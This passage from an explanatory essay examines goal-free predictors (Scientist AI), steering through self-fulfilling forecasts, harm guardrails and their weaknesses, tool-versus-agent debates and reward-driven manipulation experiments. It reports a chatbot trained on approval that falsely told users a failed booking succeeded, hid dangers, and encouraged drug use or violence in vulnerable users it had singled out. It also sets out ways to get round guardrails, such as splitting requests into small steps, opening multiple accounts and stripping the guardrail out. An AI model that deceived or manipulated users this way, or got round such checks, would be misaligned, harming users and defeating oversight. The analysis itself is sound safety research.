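In other words, the Predictor should still give the same number after accounting for people's reactions to it. Sometimes no such number exists. Suppose an app forecasts the chance of a traffic jam on a road. If the forecast is above 50%, drivers avoid the road and the real chance falls to 10%. Otherwise, they use the road and the real chance rises to 90%. Every forecast the app could publish is therefore wrong. In other cases, several numbers satisfy the equation, and a system could influence events by choosing among them while still forecasting accurately.

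### A random walk that follows its forecasts

In Example 5.6, Bengio and colleagues show how this could happen. A marker moves along the whole numbers, one step left or right at a time. Its chance of stepping right equals the released forecast of that chance, but never falls below 1/4 or rises above 3/4, so releasing any forecast within that range makes it correct.

Suppose a Predictor has acquired a preference for position +5. It can forecast 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. The marker then drifts to +5 and stays close to it. Every forecast is perfectly calibrated, so no test of accuracy would reveal the steering.

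The formal definition of consequence-invariance can reveal it. The definition considers ways of reshuffling possible futures that leave the past alone and make no difference to the prior. A consequence-invariant Predictor must give the same probability to an event and to its reshuffled counterpart. Swapping left and right is one such reshuffling, provided the prior treats all released forecasts as equally likely. A step right from +3 then corresponds to a step left from −3, and the two must have the same probability. For any position z,

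Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

If b(z) is the forecast minus one half, this means that b(−z) = −b(z) and b(0) = 0. The steering Predictor breaks the rule:

| Position of the marker | −7 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a step right that steers to +5 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Forecast the symmetry requires, given the values at +3 and +7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

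Any pull towards +5 on the right has to come with an equal pull towards −5 on the left. A consequence-invariant Predictor therefore can't bring the marker to +5 from every starting point.

Bengio and colleagues state two limits. The symmetry does not prevent a Predictor from steering the marker to 0, the centre, because pushing left on one side and right on the other satisfies it. The strength of the protection also depends on how many such symmetries exist and whether the Predictor's query language can express the mirrored events. They call this dependence a critical caveat but do not analyse it. In a variant of the example, the positions form a ring and a random shift after release makes them all equivalent, so a consequence-invariant Predictor cannot steer towards any of them.

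The mirror symmetry alone also permits the Predictor in the bottom row of the table, which draws the marker to +5 from anywhere on the right. Ruling out that Predictor would take further symmetries, and human preferences may not have many. A person's history makes either a dislike of new neighbours or a fondness for them easier to produce, so the two are not mirror images. A pull towards settled, predictable habits might resemble the pull towards 0, which the symmetry allows.

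The exact posterior provably has this invariance, but so do some badly calibrated Predictors, such as one that gives every question the same answer. A real network will almost certainly lack it at the start of training and may still lack it later. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the training process instead to treat a Predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike. They acknowledge that outsiders would find this hard to test from a Predictor's answers.

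### Choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts

Heitzig imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. If the answer is 0.1, they hold back and 0.1 turns out to be right. If it is 0.9, they invest and 0.9 turns out to be right. An answer of 0.8 would also be right, but it is unstable, because a slightly different number would start a drift towards 0.1 or 0.9. Whoever picks the number is therefore making a decision about her company, and her question provides no criterion for making it.

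Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of forecast to the scaffold, the explicit code around the Predictor, and require it to follow written criteria that others can audit. The scaffold might select the forecast that best satisfies the equation, or the one with the lowest predicted probability of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the forecast that commits to the least about the future. Written rules are clearly better than a preference hidden in a network's weights. But code that compares forecasts by the harm they would cause is a planner, and its operator decides what counts as harm. A bank might worry most about investors losing money on a bad company, while the founder might worry most about a good company failing for lack of money.

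Heitzig proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities. The calculation starts with the probability of success if the system gave no answer, which is 0.4 in the example. It adds the probability that would result from announcing 0.4, then those that would result from announcing each set it can form from the values so far, and continues until the set stops changing. Whichever part of the final set readers act on, the resulting probability is in the set, and each value in the set would result, at least approximately, from readers acting on some part of it. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the system reports that set.

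For the founder, the smallest set covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.4. If the system may report only intervals, and people's reactions meet fairly mild conditions, the set is the range between the no-answer baseline, 0.4, and the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would reach from there, 0.1. Neither set includes 0.9, because forecasts that start at 0.4 keep falling. Heitzig also offers a wider set that contains every self-fulfilling value, here 0.1 to 0.9, and leaves open which rule is better.

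The network then has no choice left to make, but someone still has to choose the rule, and the founder would care which one. The smaller set would deter investors, while the wider one would give them very little information. Heitzig accepts that the answer will influence people, since that is why they ask for it, and aims only to remove the system's discretion. The proposal also does not yet work with the scaffold, which releases a single output.

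### The safety bound

A trained network only approximates the posterior, so the remaining question is how likely it is to be wrong in a dangerous way. The designers first name a harmful event, H. A Predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers from behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H (the logarithm of its odds) by more than a set threshold, compared with releasing no answers at all. Bengio and colleagues prove that, at every step of training,

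probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Predictors can be sorted into narrow bands by loss, so that those in each band are about equally far from the posterior overall. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad limits how much training can multiply that share within a band. For example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

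The proof is short and close to a restatement of the definitions. In each band, the dangerous share before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The share after training is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell, and averaging over the bands preserves that limit. The strength of the guarantee depends on these two numbers, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly.

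They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires coordination. They describe a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1% of the Predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio makes a similar calculation for the board game Go. If a random player needs 100 good moves in a row to win and has a 1% chance of finding each one, the chance of winning is 10^−200.

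Bengio and colleagues offer the chatbot figure as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. The intuition does, and that is its weak point. A network that learns one bad general rule, such as that agreeing with a user is always safe, can misjudge flattery as harmless in all 10,000 cases at once. In the appendix, they note a similar possibility, that the rarity can collapse if the harmful errors line up with the ways in which networks of equal loss commonly differ.

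The case for a small C_bad is that training contains no signal pointing towards the dangerous Predictors. In Go, winning strategies are extremely rare among random ones, and programs find them only because the result of each game guides the search. This is a good argument that training won't produce a Predictor that steers people on purpose, but it is weaker at ruling out harmful habits that happen to accompany something the loss rewards.

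| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds if training multiplies the dangerous share by at most C_bad | Proved |
| R_shell is small | Argued from the coordination that serious harm requires |
| C_bad is small | Argued from the absence of any reward for consequences |
| With the exact posterior, the guarded system would stay under the harm threshold | Assumed; needs checking for each deployment |
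| Questions in factual syntax keep their intended meaning | Assumed; open to testing |

Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can use a simpler result, which needs only the two assumptions at the bottom of the table and enough computing power for the Predictor to converge on the posterior. This result does not apply to a Predictor that is still far from the posterior. Researchers could also test the bound's premises by training many networks and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that R_shell is small if it found many such networks, but it could not prove the claim.

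The bound measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, which may differ from the actual harm. This limitation matters especially for preference shaping, because researchers have little good data on how a year of messages changes what people want. If the dataset has the same gap, the posterior may assign low risk to such messages, and a Predictor with the same error will count as safe.

### What the guarantee leaves out

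The guarantee covers one kind of failure, in which the Predictor itself behaves as if it had harmful goals that nobody gave it. LawZero writes that its training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but that it doesn't produce a virtuous system either. Bengio and colleagues exclude intentional misuse of an honest Predictor, the safety of agents built on top of one, uncoordinated mistakes from too little data or computing power, adversarial queries, a deliberately slanted prior or dataset, and interactions between several Predictors.

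Fornasiere and colleagues want to restrict access to prevent misuse like the campaign strategist's. For a public version, they suggest it may be enough to let users ask only in factual mode and to bar questions about the behaviour of agents. The second restriction would stop the strategist, because the man with the phone is an agent, but it would also stop a health department from asking how many parents will accept a new vaccine.

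The same essay lists whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions as a question Scientist AI should answer. The answer depends on what drivers and companies do, so the ban can't be as broad as it sounds. One compromise would be to allow forecasts about crowds but not about individuals, but campaigns could use both kinds of forecast. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

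### Whether a predictor is already an agent

Fornasiere and colleagues define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. By their account, a chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained in the standard way to match its observations is not goal-directed, but it would acquire a preference if its developers gave one class double weight.

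Critics respond with the example of a network that rates chess moves by quality. It is only a classifier, but if someone connects it to a program that plays its top-rated move each turn, the system plays chess without any change to the network. On this view, whether a model is an agent depends on how people use its output, so calling it a predictor does not show that it is safe.

Predictors and agents respond differently when people change how they use the output. Suppose a player starts choosing whichever move a system rates lowest. A system trained to make the player win would learn to reverse its ratings, but one trained only to rate moves by their quality would keep giving good moves high ratings, and the player would lose. The distinction is less clear for self-fulfilling forecasts, because their truth depends partly on how people respond. It still matters to anyone who fears that an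 AI system will resist its users.

The difference between rating moves and choosing them matters less to a chess opponent, because a person who always plays a move-rater's top choice wins as many games as an engine that picks the same moves. Bengio and colleagues accept that a scaffold can make a non-agentic Predictor part of an agentic system.

### Goals that arise inside a predictor

A more worrying objection is that training for accuracy could itself produce an agent. In the discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a LessWrong post, one side argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their effects, because consequentialists are more general than collections of rules of thumb. The other side replies that developers normally fit a model to past observations and then extrapolate,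 whereas the first side is imagining an advanced agent trapped in a box and told to make its predictions match reality.

That reply answers the fear that a predictor will learn to change the world to suit its forecasts, since no output can change past data, but it doesn't answer the point about generality. Predicting a chess grandmaster or a military commander may require a network to search through plans, and a network that can search for plans that serve other people's goals might come to search for plans that serve a goal of its own. AI safety researchers call such an internal process an inner optimiser.

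Bengio and colleagues respond that, to cause harm, an inner optimiser would have to bias many safety-related answers in a consistent direction, which would raise the loss and put the network among the rare cases that the bound covers. The Explainer makes this bias harder to hide because it states its reasons in ordinary sentences, and the Predictor has to give each of them a probability consistent with the conclusion. A false "this is safe" therefore needs a series of supporting falsehoods. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge.

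However, a few thousand biased answers might barely raise the loss when training averages over an enormous range of questions. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give a minimum weight to safety questions, including every question whose answer could affect the chance of the harmful event. Developers would have to identify those questions in advance, and they might overlook one about whether a retired teacher will enjoy an article on parking, because it seems unrelated to safety.

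## How a planner can turn accurate predictions into influence

Suppose a campaign has access to an accurate predictor that has no goals. The predictor does nothing until someone asks it a question. The campaign needs a planner, which can be very simple, to turn the predictor's answers into influence.

### The planning rule

A planner has a list of possible actions and a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how much the planner wants it. For each action, the planner asks the predictor how likely each outcome would be, multiplies each probability by that outcome's utility, and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. In symbols, the total for an action a is

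V(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. The predictor supplies P, the probabilities. U, the utility, comes from the planner.

Suppose the campaign against the housing scheme plans to write to 10,000 residents, half of them homeowners and half renters. It has three letters: a plain summary of the plans, a letter about parking and a letter about rents. For each letter, the predictor estimates how many readers in each group would turn against the scheme.

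| Letter | Homeowners | Renters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Parking | 55% | 20% | 37.5% |
| Rents | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |

The strategist assigns a utility of 1 to each resident who turns against the scheme and 0 to each who doesn't, so a letter's score is the percentage of residents it persuades. The best single letter, sent to everyone, persuades 37.5%. Sending the parking letter to homeowners and the rents letter to renters persuades 52.5%, an increase of 1,500 people.

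A campaign that chose one letter at random would persuade 35% of residents on average. Using the predictor to choose one letter for everyone adds only 2.5 points, and using it to target letters to different groups adds another 15. The predictor forecasts how groups will respond, so the campaign gets all of this benefit without knowing how any particular resident will react.

Suppose a second campaign also opposes the scheme, but only wants supporters who would still agree with it after hearing both sides at a public meeting. It keeps the same table and also uses the predictor to estimate what share of the people each letter persuades would later endorse their change of mind. The estimates are 90% for the plain summary, 40% for the parking letter and 30% for the rents letter. This campaign assigns a utility of 1 to a change of mind that the resident would endorse and 0 to everything else.

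| Letter | Score among homeowners | Score among renters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 27 | 27 |
| Parking | 22 | 8 |
| Rents | 7.5 | 15 |

The second campaign sends everyone the plain summary. It uses the same predictor and the same forecasts of who would turn against the scheme, and only the planner's aim differs. But the planner's utility function isn't foolproof. Like the assistant that left Alice content with her bad diet, a planner could raise its score by manufacturing the endorsement, for example by sending a letter that leads residents to distrust whatever they hear at the meeting.

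### How accurate the predictor has to be

A planner can do well with a mediocre predictor. Suppose prediction errors change the total for any action by at most e. At worst, the best action looks e worse than it is and some other action looks e better. The planner will then choose the wrong action only if the true gap between them is no more than 2e, so it loses at most 2e.

The proof takes one line. Let V be the true total, V̂ the estimated one, a* the best action and b the action the planner picks. Then

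V(b) ≥ V̂(b) − e ≥ V̂(a*) − e ≥ V(a*) − 2e.

The outer steps hold because no estimate is off by more than e, and the middle step holds because the planner picked the action with the highest estimate.

If the forecasts in the letters example are off by up to 5 points, the campaign can lose at most 10 points in each group. In fact it would lose nothing, because the planner only needs the predictor to rank the right letter first. The parking letter leads by 25 points among homeowners and the rents letter leads by 20 among renters, so the campaign would send the same letters even if every forecast were off by 9 points.

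The bound assumes that e covers every action on the list, which becomes less likely as the list grows. Suppose a program writes 1,000 letters, each of which would persuade 30% of readers, and the predictor's errors are random with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest forecast will typically be about 46%, so the campaign will choose that letter expecting to persuade 46% of readers and will persuade only 30%. With only ten letters, the highest forecast would be about 38%. Decision theorists call this overestimation the optimiser's curse.

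Rare, large errors have a similar effect. If the predictor badly overrates one letter in 10,000, a strategist who tries forty drafts has a 0.4% chance of finding one. A program that tries 10,000 drafts has a 63% chance, and if it finds an overrated letter, it will probably choose it.

Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare questions. They argue that further training makes such errors rarer among the questions the system receives. But a search acts on the most extreme answer, which is more likely than the others to be a mistake.

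A search can also take the predictor outside its training data. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an example from the board game Go, where programs trained only on human games can have trouble answering strategies so bad that no human would play them. Similarly, a search through thousands of letters may select one unlike any that a campaign has ever sent, and the predictor would have little evidence of how people would react to it.

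The campaign can cheaply correct most of these errors by sending its ten most promising letters to a few hundred residents each and keeping the one that works best. The campaign then learns from the consequences of its letters, even though consequence-invariant training prevented the predictor from doing so.

Errors about harm are harder to correct than errors about persuasion. A quick trial would show whether a letter persuades people, but not whether a year of such letters makes them more hostile to their neighbours. If the planner may use only plans that the predictor rates as safe, a search for the most effective plan will favour those whose harm the predictor underestimates.

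### The dispute over tool AI

The exchange between Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is an early argument about how easily a predictor becomes an agent. Karnofsky proposed an advanced AI that would work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. He sketched it as a short program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, calculates each outcome's utility and selects the action with the highest. The last line reports that action to the user.

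That program uses the planning rule to find the best action and then displays it. In a 2012 essay, Karnofsky called such a system a tool. An agent does the same calculation but carries out the action instead of displaying it. *Tools versus agents*, a later forum post, describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases. If the AI is a tool, someone can read the first plan and reject it.

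Tallinn replied that a "trivial 'master' program" would remove this protection. His example was a loop that repeatedly queries the predictor to find which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. When he asked whether adding such a loop would be easy, Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." He thought a program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded human. That objection is reasonable for reducing atmospheric oxygen but weak for persuasion, which consists largely of sending people messages.

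Karnofsky was more worried about users than about master programs. He thought the system would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. He thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people. He also suspected that no intelligence could predict individual humans very precisely, just as humans can't predict exactly what an insect will do. Even if he is right, the campaign could still choose its letters, because that required only forecasts about groups.

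Gwern argues that people will add a planner because agents outcompete tools. If a trading system spends half of its time waiting for human approval, speeding up everything else can at most double its overall speed. Human checks also become less useful as the software improves. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes were increasingly deciding games in chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers.

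Gwern's most relevant example is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning. In a 2019 talk about the work, its lead author attributed the new system's advantage to considering the later effects of recommendations, and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state," instead of recommending familiar content. This is preference shaping even if the new state is harmless, such as an interest in woodworking.

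Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what data to learn from and test their ideas. For example, AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves and became superhuman only by playing against itself. If this holds in general, companies may skip the goal-free predictor and train agents directly, and the risk would then remain in the model itself.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent, an idea researchers borrowed from idealised models of human decision-makers. He expects narrow tools to win economically despite the advantages of agency. So far, the market has favoured agents, as Gwern argued it would. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are building agents because their users want them. Karnofsky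 had written that tools should be the default picture of how advanced AI would work, a prediction that *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* revisits.

An AI tool might recommend that its user turn it into an agent. According to *Tools want to become agents*, the best plan for achieving a goal makes good use of everything the user controls, including the tool itself. If a campaign strategist asked how to win the most votes, the tool might recommend connecting it to the mailing system and letting it test letters overnight. It could recommend this without any desire for independence, because the plan may score highest.

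In an interview with Robert Wiblin in April 2026, Bengio explained how to turn an honest predictor into an agent. A developer can ask it how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. The answers are enough to produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions. LawZero intends to build an agent on similar principles, and other researchers have already combined models of human choice with separate optimisers.

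If planners are so easy to build, better predictors will benefit harmful agents as well as careful users. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers the drastic step of slowing down tools that help with planning and speeding up research on agents, so that dangerous agents arrive before there are excellent predictors for them to use. This would expose people to dangerous agents sooner in order to reduce the risk from later agents with better predictors, and it assumes that the early agents would be weak enough to control.

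### Checking answers before releasing them

A less drastic response is the guardrail. Before Scientist AI's scaffold releases an answer q, it asks the predictor how likely the named harm, H, is with that answer and without any answer. The guardrail then calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(release nothing)).

Here c is the context, Q is the predictor's probability, and logit p is the log-odds of p, ln(p / (1 − p)). If Δ reaches a set threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer.

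LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause a harm the designers have specified, so the user gets no answer.

Most risky answers would be less obvious. Suppose that releasing a forecast raises the probability of H from 1.0% to 1.2%. The log-odds rise from −4.60 to −4.41, a change of 0.18. If the threshold is 0.2, the change falls below it and the scaffold releases the forecast.

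Using log-odds makes the guardrail sensitive to rare harms, which is appropriate for toxins, but more permissive about harms that are already likely. A rise from 50.0% to 50.2% changes the log-odds by only 0.008, and a threshold of 0.2 would allow a single answer to raise the probability of harm from 50% to nearly 55%. This is a serious weakness if the harm is misleading letters deciding a close vote.

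Small effects can also accumulate. If the campaign gets ten answers that each add about 0.18, and the effects are additive, the total change is about 1.84. The probability of harm then rises from 1% to about 6%, although no single answer reached the threshold. Twenty such answers would raise it to about 29%.

Giving the guardrail access to earlier answers doesn't solve this by itself. The formula compares each release with giving no answer at that point, and that baseline already includes the risk added by earlier answers. Bengio and colleagues recognise that many releases, each acceptable alone, could together create an unacceptable risk. They set a separate limit on the risk from the whole deployment and suggest dividing it among releases, perhaps through a running budget, but leave the details to future work.

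It is also unclear who should share a budget. If each user has one, the strategist can open ten accounts and get ten budgets. If all users share one, a single campaign can use it up and leave everyone else without answers. Adding up the scores of separate forecasts can also misstate their combined effect. Ten forecasts about nearly identical letters may help the campaign little more than one, while forecasts about different parts of a plan may be more useful together than the total suggests.

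Even a refusal can reveal information. Suppose the strategist asks about forty letters and the guardrail withholds three of the answers. He may guess that those three letters are the most powerful and send them. The formula for a single release doesn't count this harm, because it treats giving no answer as the baseline. Bengio and colleagues also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. One such case would be a crisis helpline asking whether a caller is in immediate danger.

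### Who decides what counts as harm

The guardrail checks only for harm as its designers define it. Bengio and colleagues leave that definition to people because choosing it is a moral decision. They concede that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. Their framework doesn't require a perfect definition, but the quality of the definition limits how well the framework protects users.

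If the campaign runs the system itself, it might define harm as a fine for breaking election law. Even a guardrail that worked perfectly could then protect the campaign instead of the residents. A public-spirited operator could ask the predictor to avoid manipulating residents, but people disagree about whether a guilt trip counts as manipulation. The predictor can allow for several meanings of the word, which would make the guardrail more cautious, but the operator still has to decide how many answers to give up for that caution.

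Sometimes the same answer has good and bad uses. A bank might ask which of five fraudulent emails would fool the most customers, so that it can warn them about that one. A fraudster might ask the same question to choose which email to send. Either can say they work for a bank, but the predictor would treat this as an unverified claim. Unless the operator checks who is asking, the guardrail has to be set for everyone who might plausibly send that question, and it will either refuse the bank or help the fraudster.

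The idea of an AI that refuses dangerous questions is older than Scientist AI. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Gwern quotes, Nick Bostrom suggests having a question-answering AI refuse when it predicts that its answer would be catastrophic. In the same passage, he warns that such a system could give its operator immense power even if it worked exactly as intended.

An operator can also run the predictor without a guardrail. The guardrail is part of the scaffold, and the trained network itself answers every query. Anyone who obtains a copy of the network can therefore query it directly. Bengio told Wiblin that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could simply remove the guardrail.

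A careful operator uses the guardrail's formula to reject actions with a high Δ, but someone who wants the harm could use it to rank actions by Δ and take the highest. Both uses require the same predictions, so a network trained only for accuracy would not distinguish between them.

In the same interview, Bengio said that a small group using AI to seize power now seemed to him probably more likely than a loss of control over AI, because he could now see a technical way to avoid unintended loss of control. So the leading advocate of goal-free prediction expects people to be the larger remaining danger if his design works.

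### Goals that people can read

Moving the goal into a scaffold also makes it easier to inspect and change. Engineers can't easily tell from a recommender's weights whether it has learned to make users angry, but they can read a line of code that gives one point for each resident who turns against a housing scheme. They can change that line without retraining the predictor, and training has given the predictor no incentive to resist the change.

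*AI Safety* describes how written criteria could work when a scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. The system compares these estimates with limits people set in advance, and can ask for human approval before installing the patch.

The consequences of a readable goal can still be hard to foresee. The company behind the news app knew that it was rewarding clicks, but its engineers couldn't tell how the recommender would get them. With a separate predictor, an auditor can ask how a plan will affect readers' opinions over the next year and compare the answer with the plan's stated purpose. The auditor could also check the records of past questions. A log of forty drafts, each with a forecast of how many people it would turn against the scheme, is good evidence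 of what the campaign was trying to do.

This only helps if someone has access to the code and the log. The campaign may keep its code private, or its strategist may read the forecasts on a screen and make the decision in his head. Even when the code is available, it may not fully specify the goal. Karnofsky's short program begins by working out what the user wants. In a modern system, a separate language model would probably do that, so the goal would partly depend on how that model interprets the request. The design can't ensure that operators keep records or explain their systems, though the law may require them to.

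A predictor can also protect people from a planner that nobody fully trusts. In Bengio and colleagues' example of the mental-health chatbot, the chatbot could make healthy users more vulnerable over many conversations. The predictor estimates the risk of each reply before the user sees it, and the scaffold blocks the dangerous ones. The predictor has no incentive to approve a reply just because the user would enjoy it.

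For this check, Bengio and colleagues define harm as severe damage to N users. If N is 100, a single reply to one person barely changes the chance that all 100 are harmed, so even a perfect predictor could correctly rate each reply as adding almost no risk. Designers would do better to define harm separately for each user.

They would also need to count the risk from the whole relationship. Suppose that each reply adds 0.05 to the log-odds of harm, enough to raise a risk of 1.00% to 1.05%. A guardrail that checks each reply separately against a threshold of 0.2 would allow every one. If the effects add up over 100 replies, the user's risk reaches about 60%. A guardrail that compared the user's risk after each reply with their risk if they had never opened the chatbot would reach its limit at the fourth reply. This comparison is harder for the predictor to make, but it is closer to what a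 worried relative would want to know.

The man with the news app could also use a predictor. Before reading another month of angry articles, he could ask the predictor how they would affect his opinions and whether his present self would approve. He would then be the planner, with his own preferences as the goal. He would still be at a disadvantage, because the campaign needs only one letter that works, while he would have to check everything he reads. He would also think to check only if he already suspected a problem.

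### What moves to the planner and what disappears

If the predictor's training works as intended, the model won't manipulate people to increase its own reward. The predictor then has no aim that competes with those of its user, whether that is a campaign, a health service or a worried parent.

Whoever sets the planner's utility function determines whether it has an incentive to manipulate people and which effects on them it penalizes. The capability to manipulate remains in the predictor, where any planner that can query the predictor can use it.

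A planner can also manipulate people without anyone intending it. Suppose the news company replaces its recommender with a goal-free predictor and a simple planner that maximises clicks over a year. As before, a calm feed gets 50 clicks per hundred articles, while an angry feed gets 40 at first and 70 once the man has become bitter. If he reads a hundred articles a month and takes three months to change, the calm feed gets 600 clicks over the year and the angry one gets 750. The planner picks the angry feed, although nobody at the company asked it to change his politics.

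The new planner can find this strategy by calculation before the man reads any articles, whereas the old recommender had to discover it through trial and error and might never have done so. In this respect, separating the predictor from the planner could make unintended manipulation more reliable.

Separating the predictor from the planner also makes the manipulation easier to prevent. If the planner counted only the first month's clicks, it would choose the calm feed, which gets 50 clicks to the angry feed's 40. The company could also use the predictor to forecast how each feed would change the man's opinions, and give the planner an objective that discourages changing them. The planner used the forecast that he would become bitter when it chose the angry feed, so the company could have known this would happen before it sent the first article.

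## Training experiments in which influence is rewarded

Training experiments test whether a system with a control incentive learns to act on it. Researchers change what a model gets rewarded for, keep everything else the same, and see whether its behaviour towards people changes.

### Predictors that make people easier to predict

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether a system scored only on accuracy would start changing people to make them more predictable. They call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve the score, and "revealed" if the training method would find that behaviour, given enough data and capacity. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the scoring stays the same.

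One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to count only the current round, so it should always defect, and with simple training it almost always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 points per round and one that always defects gets −1/2, so comparing their latest scores favours the cooperator even if no learner looks ahead.

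Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. A small neural network predicts which type of article each simulated user will click, and the site puts an article of that type at the top of the page. By design, users become more interested in any topic they see there, and they visit less often if the top article doesn't interest them. Over 20 paired runs, population-based training made the network more accurate and made users' interests shift faster and further. This extra shift appeared only in networks that were right more than 60% of the time.

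The set-up closely resembles the case of the company that trained twenty recommenders and kept the most profitable one. Training rewarded the network only for accurate predictions, but users saw those predictions before they clicked, and selection favoured networks whose users had become predictable. This supports the strict rule in consequence-invariant training against scoring or selecting a predictor by events it has influenced.

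Context swapping, a milder remedy, was less reliable. It repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of its environment, so any benefit from a learner's changes goes to another learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of simple training, but it did not work well on the news site.

### Recommenders that plan further ahead

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares two recommenders, one that maximises engagement with the next item and one that maximises engagement over a longer period. The simulated users' tastes lie on a circle and drift towards those that are convenient given what the users expect to see. The researchers made users' choices less random in two regions of the circle, which gives a recommender an incentive to move users there.

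Because engagement reflects whatever tastes users have at the time, Carroll and colleagues also scored each chosen item by users' initial tastes and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. These two sets of tastes define a rough "trust region" of changes that the researchers consider safe. The penalised recommenders maximise the sum of engagement and these two scores.

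| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes after random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by almost a third, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty prevented most of this and reduced the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, but an advertising business probably wouldn't. The increase in the total is also less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise exactly that total. A company might prefer the short-sighted recommender with the penalty, which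 did better on every measure than the one without it, although Carroll and colleagues regard its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary.

Because a real company can't observe its users' tastes, the researchers trained a neural network to predict choices, using 7,500 records of what earlier users had seen and picked. They then used the network to train new recommenders. The long-horizon recommender trained this way without a penalty got an engagement of 6.40 from the original simulated users and scored −1.24 by their initial tastes, worse than the one trained directly on those users. A network that only predicted choices was enough to train a recommender to shift people's tastes. It was also enough to train a careful recommender, which had a total of 15.52.

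The network estimated a total of 15.15 for the careful recommender, close to the true 15.52, but 7.17 for the harmful one, far above the true 3.36. It still ranked the two correctly, but it greatly underestimated the damage, which is the error to expect when a search exploits a predictor's mistakes.

### Chatbots that learn whom to mislead

With language models, the reward is often approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-tuned model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The same kind of model simulated the users in all but one setting, which used GPT-4o-mini.

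In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about the failure, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. When users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, it learned to leave out the dangers, because the simulation was set up so that users who went ahead were happier and gave higher ratings. The original model had behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, and its behavior changed after only a few rounds of training.

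Most real users would object to some of this, so the researchers reran a therapy setting so that only a few users rewarded harmful encouragement. When 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them in drug use or violence, while it gave the other 98% suitable advice. Treating the two groups differently gets the most approval. The descriptions suggested that the 2% were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also emerged without that hint.

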